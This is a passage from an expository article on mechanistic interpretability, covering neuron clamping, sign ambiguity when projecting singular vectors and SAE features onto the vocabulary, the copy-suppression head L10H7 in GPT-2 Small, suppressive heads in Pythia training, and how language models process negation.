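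The intervention clamped every negative pre-activation of the chosen neurons to zero and left positive ones unchanged. Since Swish(0) is zero, a clamped neuron writes nothing whenever its gate input would have been negative. The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. Clamping the top 2% of neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, which is a rise of 0.69 in average loss. Doubling Qwen's perplexity required clamping 5%. Clamping the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

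A model that gets worse in general will also get worse at grammar, so Kong and colleagues added a second control. They applied the same clamp to enough of the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances to match the perplexity increase from the top 1%. This took about half of all neurons in Mistral, 35 to 40% in Llama and 20% in Qwen. They then tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs of nearly identical sentences, using one set of 67,000 pairs and another of about 350,000. Only the clamp on the Wasserstein neurons caused large drops in accuracy.

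Llama showed the reverse pattern on eight tests of reasoning, reading and factual knowledge, with the exception of TruthfulQA. Clamping the 1% of Wasserstein neurons raised the error rate by about 4 percentage points, while clamping the matched control raised it by about 11. The Wasserstein clamp increased the loss mainly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles.

This is good evidence that one can't treat Swish as ReLU, at least for a small set of neurons, but it is not evidence that these neurons promote their bottom tokens. The clamp acts on the gate input, and the activation is positive when the gate and linear inputs are both negative. So the experiment removed weak writes of both signs and kept the large negative activations that come from a positive gate input and a negative linear input. Its effects were also strongest in early layers, where vocabulary projections are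 least informative.

Pythia, another family of models in the study, has plain GELU neurons, so the clamp removes exactly the small reversed writes, each at most $0.17\,w$ per neuron. Kong and colleagues followed the same neurons through training and found that clamping them did increasing damage as their unusual distributions emerged. Each reversed write is weak, but a layer contains thousands of neurons, and many may be slightly negative at once.

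### Singular vectors and principal components

Neurons are not the only directions that researchers project onto the vocabulary. A head's OV matrix or an MLP layer's output matrix can be split by singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad Mx = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x)\,u_k$$

Each term measures the input along a direction $v_k$ and writes along a direction $u_k$, with a strength $\sigma_k$ that is never negative. The $v_k$ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the $u_k$. Replacing $(u_k, v_k)$ with $(-u_k, -v_k)$ leaves the term unchanged, since $(-u_k)(-v_k)^{\top} = u_k v_k^{\top}$. Both versions are correct, and the numerical routine determines which one a program returns.

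The only action of the matrix $M = -5\,e\,e^{\top}$ is to suppress the direction $e$, a unit vector that points towards the unembedding row for "love". Given the input $2e$, it writes $-10e$. The singular value has to be positive, so it is 5, and the minus sign must go into one of the two singular vectors.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector $u$ | $-e$ | $e$ |
| Input vector $v$ | $e$ | $-e$ |
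| Position of "love" in the projection of $u$ | bottom | top |
| $v \cdot x$ for the input $2e$ | 2 | −2 |
| Output $5\,(v \cdot x)\,u$ | $-10e$ | $-10e$ |

Under the second choice, the output vector on its own looks like a promoter of "love". The suppression is visible only in the pair, because $u$ and $v$ point in opposite directions under either choice. The matrix also turns an input of $-2e$ into $+10e$, so it reverses the sign of any input along $e$. The head that McDougall and colleagues studied behaves much like this matrix, since its OV circuit lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to.

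In a real model, the input and output vectors may not lie along the same line, so their dot product isn't always informative. A more general test is to compute a direction's contribution to a token's logit. If a head attends to a source vector $x_s$ with full weight, one singular direction adds $\sigma\,(u_t \cdot u)(v \cdot x_s)$ to the logit of token $t$, where $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding. Flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ doesn't change this number. A negative value means that the direction lowers $t$'s logit when the head attends to $s$.

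Early SVD readings did not use such pairs. A 2022 blog post that popularised the method projected singular vectors of GPT-2 Medium's OV and MLP matrices onto the vocabulary and listed the highest-scoring tokens for each. It reported that about 70 to 80% of the leading 50 vectors in later layers had a recognisable theme. However, the top list depends on the arbitrary sign that the software returned, so if only one end of a direction has a theme, chance determines whether the list shows it. The post also observed that the first singular vector often has the most frequent words at the top, but in one head apparently has the least frequent, which might be due only to a flipped sign.

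Changing the sign of a singular vector keeps its themes but moves them to the other list, so one vector's top list does not show whether the matrix promotes a theme. This matters more as singular directions become a unit of analysis. *Beyond Components* (2025), for example, splits heads and MLP layers into such directions to look for separate computations inside one component.

When two singular values are equal, even the line is arbitrary. Rotating the two output vectors within their plane, and the two input vectors in the same way within theirs, gives another valid decomposition. When the values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can mix the two directions and therefore their token lists.

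Attention heads have a similar sign ambiguity. The OV matrix is a product, $W_O W_V$, and flipping the signs of a column of $W_O$ and the matching row of $W_V$ leaves the product unchanged. So the vocabulary projection of one column of $W_O$ has no meaningful top or bottom, although the projection of the head's full output does.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors, such as residual streams from many texts, varies most. The variance along $p$ and $-p$ is the same, so the choice between them is arbitrary. A text with vector $x$ has the coordinate $p \cdot (x - \bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average vector, and this coordinate changes sign with $p$. The product $\big(p \cdot (x - \bar x)\big)\,p$ stays the same when $p$ is flipped, and it is the part of the text's departure from the average that lies along $p$. To label the ends of a principal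 component, one needs texts with high and low coordinates as well as the token lists.

### Opposite pairs in sparse autoencoders

Most SAEs avoid the ambiguity by keeping activations at zero or above. The SAE uses an encoder vector to compute each feature's activation from the residual stream, then multiplies the activation by a decoder vector $d$. Researchers project $d$ onto the vocabulary. An active feature always adds a positive multiple of $d$, so its bottom tokens are those it lowers relative to the rest.

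But a model may store a quantity that can go either way along one line, and a non-negative feature can represent only half of a line. An SAE then needs two features with opposite vectors. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such pairs among dense features, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. For each feature $i$ they computed

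$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(\text{enc}_i, \text{enc}_j)\,\cos(\text{dec}_i, \text{dec}_j)$$

A perfectly opposite partner has a cosine of −1 on both sides, which gives a score of 1. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in both Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, and in two kinds of SAE.

The score alone can't show that the partners are opposite, because two nearly identical features would also score close to 1. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and report finding no such duplicates. To test whether dense features come from the model or from the training of the SAE, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the residual stream and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features, but removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other features did not have this effect. This is fairly strong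 evidence that the directions are in the model, though it does not show that each pair tracks a single quantity.

The combined activation of one pair of SAE features near the end of Gemma correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's prediction (how evenly the probabilities are spread). Another pair consistently accounts for most of the first principal component of the residual stream, with a cosine above 0.75. The SAE has split this component, which has no natural sign, into two features with definite signs.

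If two decoder vectors are exact opposites, the bottom list of one is the top list of the other. A reader can see both ends of the line from the two top lists, but only if they know that the features are opposites. An SAE that allowed negative activations could represent the line with one feature. That feature would have the same sign ambiguity as a singular vector, since flipping both its encoder and decoder vectors would change only the sign of its activation.

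Opposite vectors need not have opposite meanings. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of opposite vectors in the middle of Gemma that divide a text by topic. In one text, one vector was active on facts about a casino and its opposite on the search for a buyer. In another, they divided healthcare from a press conference. The researchers pushed the model towards one vector or the other in 11 such pairs and had a language model judge which vector's example texts the output resembled. The judge found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. The ends of these directions seem to get their meaning from context, so a fixed list of tokens would be a poor label for either.

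## How does a copy-suppression head lower a token's probability?

The head that lowers the logit of "love" after "All's fair in love and" is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7, counting both from zero). It is a negative head, which mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular completions. McDougall and colleagues use the term copy suppression for the way it lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the context. They released the work in 2023 and published it in November 2024. To their knowledge, it was the most complete account of what a single component does in a language model. It covers only one head in a small, old model, and the figures below are for that head unless stated otherwise.

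### Copying, attention and suppression

Copy suppression has three steps. First, in the prompt "All's fair in love and", components before layer 10 copy "love" from the context, so the residual stream at "and" already gives "love" a high probability as the next token. Second, L10H7 reads this stream, and its QK circuit gives a large attention weight to the position where "love" occurred. Third, its OV circuit writes a vector that points away from the unembedding row for "love". If the head would add −4 to the logit of "love" at full attention, it adds −2 when its attention is 0.5. This is the same change that lowered the probability of "love" from 0.54 to 0.14 in the five-token example. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing (2023) report in *All's Fair in Love and Love* that the model completes the phrase as "love and love" when they remove the head.

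The same thing happens in ordinary text. A picture caption in the BBC's *Analysis reveals popular Adobe passwords* begins "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords". After "guess", the earlier layers predict a second "Adobe". L10H7 attends back to the first "Adobe" and lowers that token's logit, which raises the probability of "passwords". This doesn't require any information about passwords, because softmax redistributes the probability that "Adobe" loses among all the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. In another example, the model predicts "Beijing" after "A university in" because Beijing was mentioned earlier, but the text continues with "Northeastern".

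To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues looked for the places in OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data, where removing the head raised the loss most. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's loss-reducing effect. They sampled from these and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- One of the ten most probable tokens at the head's input already appeared in the context.
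- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

About 80% of the sample met all three criteria. But the sample contains only cases where the head helped a lot, so it is weak evidence about the other 95% of the text. To study the rest, the researchers examined the weights and then ran an ablation over the whole distribution.

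### What the head writes

For L10H7, the token-by-token table of the OV circuit, with a column for each token the head might attend to, is

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where $\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$ is the output of the first MLP layer for each token's embedding. An entry on the diagonal has the same token for its row and its column, so it shows what attending to a token does to that token's own logit. The numbers in this small version are invented:

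| Change in the logit of | Attending to "love" | Attending to "war" | Attending to "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | −4.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| war | 0.3 | −3.5 | −0.2 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

In a copy-suppression head, each diagonal entry should be the lowest in its column, as it is here for "love" and "war" but not for "the". A copying head would instead have large positive numbers on the diagonal.

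GPT-2 Small seems to identify tokens mainly by the output of its first MLP layer, which supports using that layer in the analysis. McDougall and colleagues subtracted the original embedding from the residual stream just after this layer on 3,000 documents. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the raw embedding is evidently not needed after that point.

In the full table, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens. With 50,257 rows, this would happen by chance for about 0.02% of tokens. The entry is in the lowest 5% of its column for 98.86% of tokens. This calculation assumes that the head attends to only one position and that the residual stream there holds only the token's identity, so the researchers also checked the head's output on OpenWebText. For every pair of positions where the head's attention was above 10%, they ranked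 the vocabulary by how the head's output from the source position affected each token's logit. The attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of pairs. The weights therefore predict the head's behaviour on real text quite well.

In 42.00% of pairs, however, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but another token ranked below it. In 90% of those cases, the lowest token was a variant of the attended one under rules that covered capitalisation, plurals, shared roots, leading spaces and how the tokenizer splits words. For example, the head may lower "prison" most when it attends to "prisons", and "Berkeley" most when it attends to "keley", the second half of that word. If the two percentages refer to the same pairs, the most suppressed token was either the attended token or a variant of it in about 74% of pairs.

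Similar tokens have similar unembedding rows, so a head that writes against one token's row also lowers the logits of the others. But this can't explain why a variant of the attended token would fall further than the attended token itself. The average cosine similarity between their rows was 0.52, so a head that wrote only along the attended token's row would lower the variant further only if the variant's row were about 1.9 times as long. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head performs "semantic copy suppression", lowering a whole family of related tokens.

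The tokens that the head suppresses least when it attends to them are mostly function words, such as "of", "that", "their", "the", "in" and "to". The researchers later use this exception when they ask why the head exists.

### Where the head looks

An OV circuit that lowers whatever the head attends to would do damage if the head attended at random. The QK circuit has a similar table, in which each row stands for what the stream at the current position contains and each column for a token in the context:

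$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

For the row "love", the researchers set the query input to the unembedding row for "love", which is the simplest residual stream that would predict "love". Each entry in that row is then the attention score the head would give to one possible source token. If the head attends most to the predicted token, the diagonal entry should be the highest in its row. It was for 95.72% of tokens.

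The result is harder to interpret in GPT-2 because the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The same vector represents "love" as the current token at the input and as the predicted token at the output. Duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, might therefore pass the test without responding to predictions.

As a control, McDougall and colleagues replaced the query with embeddings, which represent the current token. They then compared the diagonal entry's rank in its row, where 1 is best. L3H0 is one of the duplicate-token heads.

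| Head | Query stands for the predicted token | Query stands for the current token |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | median rank 1 | median rank 64 to 79 |
| L3H0 | median rank about 1,900 | median rank 2 |

The two heads show opposite patterns, which is strong evidence that L10H7 matches predictions to the context. L10H7 would still give some preference to earlier copies of the current token, because a median rank of 79 is within the top 0.2% of the vocabulary. Among heads that copy names to the output, the best median rank under any choice of query and key was 561.

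### How much of the head's effect is copy suppression?

The tables describe idealised inputs, so the researchers also tested how much of the head's effect on real text comes from copy suppression. They removed everything else from the head's output and measured how much the predictions changed. They call this method copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA).

The head's output at a position $D$ is an attention-weighted sum of vectors $r_S = W_{OV}\, x_S$, one for each source position $S$. The OV part of CSPA keeps only the component of $r_S$ along the unembedding row of the source token, and only if that component is negative. For the source token "love", it keeps any part of $r_S$ that lowers the logit of "love" and discards the rest. The QK part keeps only the 5% of source tokens that the stream at $D$ predicts most strongly. CSPA replaces everything it discards with average values.

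The comparison uses KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\pi$ is the model's normal prediction and $\pi'$ its prediction after an ablation, then

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \sum_t \pi_t \log \frac{\pi_t}{\pi'_t}$$

This is zero if the ablation changes nothing. McDougall and colleagues averaged it over OpenWebText for CSPA and for mean ablation of the head's direct effect, and defined

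$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{CSPA}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

If mean ablation changed the predictions by 0.100 on average and CSPA changed them by 0.0231, CSPA would explain 76.9% of the effect, the figure the researchers report. They also applied each part of CSPA alone.

| What the ablation restricts | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Source tokens (QK part) | 95.2% |
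| Direction of the output (OV part) | 81.1% |
| Both (CSPA) | 76.9% |

The two losses, 4.8% and 18.9%, add up to roughly the combined loss of 23.1%, so most of what CSPA misses is in the directions the head writes. Part of the gap is probably the extra suppression of variants such as "prison". CSPA keeps this suppression only to the extent that the variants' unembedding rows resemble the attended token's.

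The 76.9% is a share of the KL divergence, and the share of the head's change to the logits that CSPA preserves could be much lower. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error in the logits, so even a moderately good imitation of the head gets a high percentage. In the five-token example, where the head's full write on "love" is −2, an imitation that wrote only −1 would count as explaining 79% of the effect.

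When the researchers ran the same procedure on the other heads in layers 9 to 11, many of them scored above 50%, though L10H7 scored highest. Late heads seem to get fairly high scores whether or not they suppress copying, so the gap between L10H7 and the other heads is better evidence for copy suppression than L10H7's score of 76.9% alone.

On average, CSPA preserves 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but errors on different tokens can cancel in that average. When the researchers used the absolute change in loss at each token, the figure fell to 45%. One reason is that CSPA keeps only strongly predicted source tokens, so it tends to discard cases where the head lowers an improbable token that turns out to come next. Lowering such a token raises the loss but hardly changes the KL divergence.

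The description is more accurate where the head has a larger effect. In the 1% of cases where mean ablation changed the predictions most, CSPA explained 88.1% of the KL divergence. In the 1% where ablation changed the loss most, CSPA explained 73.3% of the absolute change.

### What the account leaves out

McDougall and colleagues do not explain precisely when the head acts or how strongly. If the model predicts "Adobe" and "Adobe" is in the context, we can tell that the head will lower that token, but not by how much. This matters because repetition is often correct. The head raises the loss nearly as often as it lowers it, so it is far from a reliable detector of wrong copies. This is less unusual than it sounds, since most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens.

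The other gap concerns the query, the vector the head computes from the stream at the current position to decide where to attend. CSPA keeps the head's real attention weights and only discards some sources, so it can't show what produced those weights. In a separate ablation, the researchers left the OV circuit intact but recalculated the attention score for each source token using only the part of the stream that lies along that token's unembedding row. This should have changed little if the query depended only on how strongly the model was predicting each token, but the ablation recovered only 25% of the KL divergence.

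The failures often involved proper nouns, so the researchers also let the calculation use the unembedding rows of variants. They fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 numbers in total. These changes raised the recovery to 61% on text not used for fitting. In 57 of 6,000 test cases, the result still differed substantially from the original model, and in 39 of these the head had attended most to a capitalised word.

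Part of the information that directs L10H7's attention lies outside the unembedding direction. In prompts that GPT-2 completes with a name, the researchers split what earlier copying heads contribute to L10H7's query into a part along the name's unembedding row and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was slightly more important. The researchers do not know what it represents, but it tends to matter in the same cases as the part along the unembedding row. This suggests that both parts belong to the same mechanism, since an unrelated reason for attending would also show up in cases where the other was absent.

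The keys, which come from the source positions, are not fully explained either. On the texts where the head helps most, its average attention to its favoured tokens was 0.21. Computing each key only from the token's own embedding, as transformed by the first MLP layer, lowered that attention by a median of 0.09.

*All's Fair in Love and Love* lists the query as its main limitation. The researchers write that they were long convinced the head mostly read the unembedding direction, because they had only run experiments that made it look that way. For example, the 95.72% result shows that a pure prediction of "love" would be enough to draw the head's attention to "love", but on real text the residual stream is never a pure prediction of one token.

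### Entropy and calibration

Most attention heads make the prediction more concentrated, which lowers its entropy, $H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$. When McDougall and colleagues subtracted each head's direct contribution from the final logits, they found that L10H7 raised entropy the most. This is expected of a head that lowers the logits of tokens the model already favours. In the five-token example, lowering the logit of "love" by 2 raises the entropy from 1.08 to 1.15.

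Higher entropy is useful only if the model was overconfident. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.7, for example, are correct, and if it is overconfident, fewer are. The researchers plotted accuracy against predicted probability and scored how closely the departure from perfect calibration resembled that of a model that makes every prediction with complete certainty. A score of 1 means complete overconfidence and 0 means perfect calibration.

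*Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head* reports that L10H7 reduces overconfidence while most other heads increase it. It also reports that removing the head's direct effect moves the model from overconfident to underconfident. These statements conflict, since removing an effect that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The first is more plausible because it comes from the paper's head-by-head measurements and agrees with the entropy result. The sentence about removal probably has the direction reversed.

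Mean-ablating the head's direct path raises the average loss per token by 0.0102, from about 3.03, and ablating the indirect paths through later components raises it by 0.0016. An increase of 0.01 is small relative to the total loss but sizeable for one head, and half of the head's benefit comes from 5% of the tokens.

### Why would such a head form?

The heads that copy tokens could in principle learn to copy less, so it is odd that a model uses a later head to undo some of their copying. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they label speculative. They also warn that the reason the head formed early in training may differ from how it reduces the loss in the finished model.

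One theory, suggested by the calibration results, is that the head prevents overconfidence. Raising the probability of a correct token from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.01. If the same change halves another token's probability and that token comes next, the loss rises by 0.69. A head that held back very confident predictions would therefore prevent some large losses. But any head that suppresses wrong copies would also improve calibration, so the improvement could be a by-product. The researchers propose checking whether the head, when it first forms, helps mainly on tokens the model was already predicting with near certainty.

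Another theory is that the head corrects naive copying. Most words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared, so heads in early layers can reduce the loss by copying words from the context without regard to grammar or sense. This copying would produce errors like "love and love", and a head in a later layer could learn to cancel the copies that don't fit. If the theory is right, copy-suppression heads should form at about the same time in training as copying.

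In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that heads in three small Pythia models were already copying a repeated name, at the expense of the right answer, when the head that later suppressed it had almost no effect. There was therefore something to correct before suppression developed. They do not know why copying develops first, but suggest that the training data could determine the order. In the smallest model, the wrong name had an average probability of only 2.4% at that stage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the head forms to restrain near-certain predictions. However, this evidence comes from a single narrow task, and L10H7 is in a different model.

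The remaining theory is that negative heads might form to cancel each token's initial tendency to predict its own repetition. This tendency arises because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. Before any layer acts, and ignoring the final normalisation, the logit a token gives itself is the dot product of its embedding with its unembedding row. In GPT-2 these are the same vector, so the logit is the vector's squared length, which is always positive and usually large. The researchers found the strongest negative heads in GPT-2 Small and a set of GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, each of which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

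But McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which have separate matrices, so the shared matrix can't be the whole cause. Those models also train without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout isn't a necessary cause. And in the fully trained GPT-2, L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love", whereas a head that cancelled self-repetition would attend to the current token. The theory could still be right about how the head began. One test would be to check whether the head attends mostly to the current token early in training.

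All three theories are consistent with L10H7's failure to suppress function words, so this failure doesn't help to choose between them. The unembedding rows of function words in GPT-2 Small tend to be shorter than average, which may make predictions of these words less confident and also makes their self-repetition logits small. Seeing "of" once hardly changes the chance of seeing it again, so copying it in early heads would do little to improve predictions.

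## Where else have suppressive attention heads been found?

Researchers came across suppressive heads twice in 2022, before the work on L10H7. In both cases the heads lowered the logit of the correct next token, which is hard to explain by studying a single task.

### Anti-induction heads and negative name-movers

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, an induction head attends from the later "Barack" to the earlier "Obama" and raises the logit of "Obama". In large models, they also observed heads that search for the same pattern but lower the logit of the token that followed it, here "Obama". They called these anti-copying prefix-search heads, and McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads.

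*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) describes the other example in GPT-2 Small. The paper studies indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Three heads, the name movers, do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. L10H7 and another late head, L11H10, lower the logit of "Mary", so the paper calls them negative name movers. Their effect is too weak to change the model's top prediction.

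These heads lower the logit of the right answer because copy suppression lowers a copied token's logit whether or not the copy is correct. McDougall and colleagues split L10H7's attention score into the contributions of earlier components and found that the head attends more to "Mary" than to "John" mostly because of two of the name movers.

### The same heads on random tokens

The "Barack" example may be copy suppression too. Induction heads in earlier layers predict "Obama", and "Obama" is in the context, so a copy-suppression head would lower it. To test whether the same heads do both anti-induction and copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues scored each head in several models, including GPT-2 and Pythia. The anti-induction score measures how strongly a head suppresses the next token in a repeated sequence of random tokens. The copy-suppression score measures how strongly it suppresses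 the copied name in the name task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 scored highest on both.

A random sequence contains no names or grammar, so a head that suppresses tokens in both settings can't be using a rule specific to names. But the correlation leaves out heads that suppress in only one setting, so it doesn't show how many suppressive heads are general. It also doesn't show what triggers them. An anti-induction head might respond to the repeated pattern itself, or only to the induction heads' prediction. One could test this by removing the induction heads and checking whether the head still lowers the logit for "Obama", which it should do only if it detects the pattern itself.

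For GPT-2 Medium, McDougall and colleagues repeated the weight-based test of where a head attends. The two heads that stood out were among the three most negative heads on the name task. This is fairly good evidence that the motif occurs in more than one model, since the test uses only the weights and no data about names. But the test missed the third head, and it covers only the attention half of the mechanism.

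For Pythia, the only evidence is the two scores, which are lower than in GPT-2. McDougall and colleagues worked out the mechanism only in GPT-2 Small.

### Copying develops before suppression

Dahiya and Blondin found that copying comes before suppression by using the name task to follow three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, through training. They measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. Early in training, all three models preferred the repeated name. The 160M model did worst after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when it favoured the correct name in 31.7% of prompts, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, so the loss would not have revealed the problem. Nine other 160M training runs, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all had the same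 dip.

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that favoured the repeated name at the low point. They selected the heads on one set of prompts and tested them on others by replacing each head's output with its average on prompts where no name was repeated. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. In another test, they replaced only the information that the heads received from the first mention of the repeated name with information from a different name. The heads' output then shifted towards the new name, which is good evidence that the heads copy names. They are probably not the whole cause, because the logit difference at the low point in the 410M model was −0.70, more than twice the size of the 0.29 improvement.

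They then looked for the head that does most to correct this error at the last checkpoint. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over prompts with the same sentence template. They called the head whose replacement most reduced the preference for the correct name the "mature suppressing head", and traced it back to the low point.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
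| Attention to the repeated name at the low point | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Attention to the repeated name after training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Direct projection on the repeated name at the low point | −0.034 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| Direct projection on the repeated name after training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Drop in the final logit difference when the head is replaced | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |

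The attention values measure how much the last position in the prompt attends to the second mention of the repeated name. At the low point, the heads barely attend to that name and hardly affect its logit.

The selection method would also pick a head that raised the correct name, so the negative projections are independent evidence that the Pythia heads lower the repeated one. But the method could not have found a head like L10H7, which lowers the correct name in this task and so has the opposite effect on the answer. It is also unclear whether the Pythia heads are copy-suppression heads in the strict sense. They might attend to "John" because earlier heads predict it or simply because it has occurred twice, and their attention weights don't distinguish these explanations.

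Attention seems to develop faster than the output. In the 160M model, 1,000 steps after the low point, attention had reached 0.849, but the projection was only −1.34, about a fifth of its final value. In the 410M model, attention at the next measured checkpoint was 0.722, more than twice its final value, while the projection was −0.25. Some of the later growth in the projections may reflect larger vectors throughout the model, which the final normalisation would cancel.

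Dahiya and Blondin also copied the finished head's weights into the same head of the model at its low point and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85 in the 160M model, from −0.70 to +1.88 in the 410M model and from −0.54 to +0.98 in the 1B model, which closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap to the finished models. The early models must already have contained much of the information the head needs, since the new weights worked with the existing activations. Other parts of the model also improve with training, since the finished models still preferred the correct name in 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts when the researchers replaced the head's output.

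Two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford show a similar order. Replacing the head that later became suppressive had almost no effect at step 1,500, but at the end of training it lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other. The suppressing head differed between the models, so its position seems to depend on the training run. In OLMo-1B, information at the second mention of the repeated name also changed from slightly harmful to very helpful during training, but that experiment did not identify a suppressing head.

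### Does negation work by suppression?

A model could process "not" by suppression. Given the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", it could raise the logits of animals in general and then lower those of amphibians. Or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly raises the logits of words such as "mammal". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of both mechanisms in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

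They wrote 162 questions in four templates each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts with and without a negation. Llama preferred the correct answer in 95.2% of cases without the negation but only 50.5% with it. Mistral fell from 96.3% to 45.2%. But adding the negation shifted the logit difference in the right direction in more than 95% of pairs, so both models were processing it to some extent.

Attention in later layers worked against the negation. Zhou and colleagues let the last token in these layers attend only to itself and the first token, so that it could receive no information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 67.8% in Llama and 65.9% in Mistral. They chose the layer where the restriction began based on results on these prompts, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

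They then applied the unembedding to the attention output of layers 10 to 18 at the last token. They used a language model to check whether any of the ten highest-scoring tokens related to the negated phrase, and whether any of the lowest-scoring ones related to the concept being negated. For example, "solid" was near the top for the phrase "not gas", and "Europeans" and "europe" were near the bottom when the negated concept was "Europe". In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer had a match at the top, and in more than 30%, at least one had a match at the bottom. In Llama, both kinds of match were most frequent at layer 14, close to where blocking attention reduced accuracy on negated prompts the most.

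Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms and that construction is more central. The examples make it plausible that both exist, but the percentages are weaker evidence of which matters more. One matching token in any of nine layers is enough for an example to count, however small its effect on the answer. Many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so chance matches should be more common at the top. The projections also combine all the heads in a layer, so if one head lowers "Europe" while another raises it, the sum may show neither effect.

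Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) examined individual heads in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* Their benchmark has about 105,000 pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and the same question with "not". They tested eight models, including the commercial models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it repeated that answer for the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Models did this more often when they were more confident in their original answer.

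Yoon and colleagues did most of their internal analysis on Gemma 3-12B-IT, using cases where it successfully changed its answer. Head L31H13 was among those that changed most. In the ordinary question, it attends to tokens that identify the answer, such as "Spain", and supports that answer. With the negation, its attention to these tokens fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. In an example where the answer changed from "Red" to "Blue", the researchers subtracted the head's original output from its output under negation and projected the difference onto the vocabulary. The difference lowered the scores of variants of "Red" but raised those of words related to black instead of "Blue", so the head's change worked against the original answer without promoting the new one.

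The projection of a difference can have "Red" at the bottom even if the head never lowers the logit of "Red". Suppose L31H13 adds 3 to that logit when its attention is 36.3%. If its attention falls to 8.6% and nothing else changes, it adds about 0.7. The difference is −2.3, but both contributions are positive. On this evidence, L31H13 supports the original answer less under negation, but it hasn't been shown to be a negative head like L10H7.

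The head's effect is also small. When Yoon and colleagues restored its normal contribution from the answer-related tokens, the log-probability of the original answer rose by only 0.13. This closed 0.8% of the gap between the negated and ordinary prompts, measured by comparing the log-probabilities of the original and new answers. Restoring the full outputs of five selected heads closed 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random heads from the same layers. Restoring 256 selected MLP neurons closed 24.7%, so attention heads are only part of the mechanism.

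Another of the five, L25H8, is a better candidate for active suppression. Removing its output entirely raised the log-probability of the original answer by 1.47 and lowered that of the new answer by 0.49, so the head's overall effect is to oppose the original answer. But its vocabulary projection favours answers of the right type in general, such as colours when the question asks for a colour, so the suppression probably happens through later components that read its output.

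Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to late attention heads that promote the answer to the un-negated prompt, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak. In Gemma's failures, L31H13's attention to the answer-related tokens still fell, but only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Removing the selected heads' remaining contributions from those tokens changed the answer in only about 5% of failures, so weak suppression by these heads can't be the main cause. The two explanations are compatible, since a correction may be too weak because other heads support the original answer. But the studies used different models and prompts, and neither directly tested the other's explanation.

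### Do some heads favour facts or only oppose copying?

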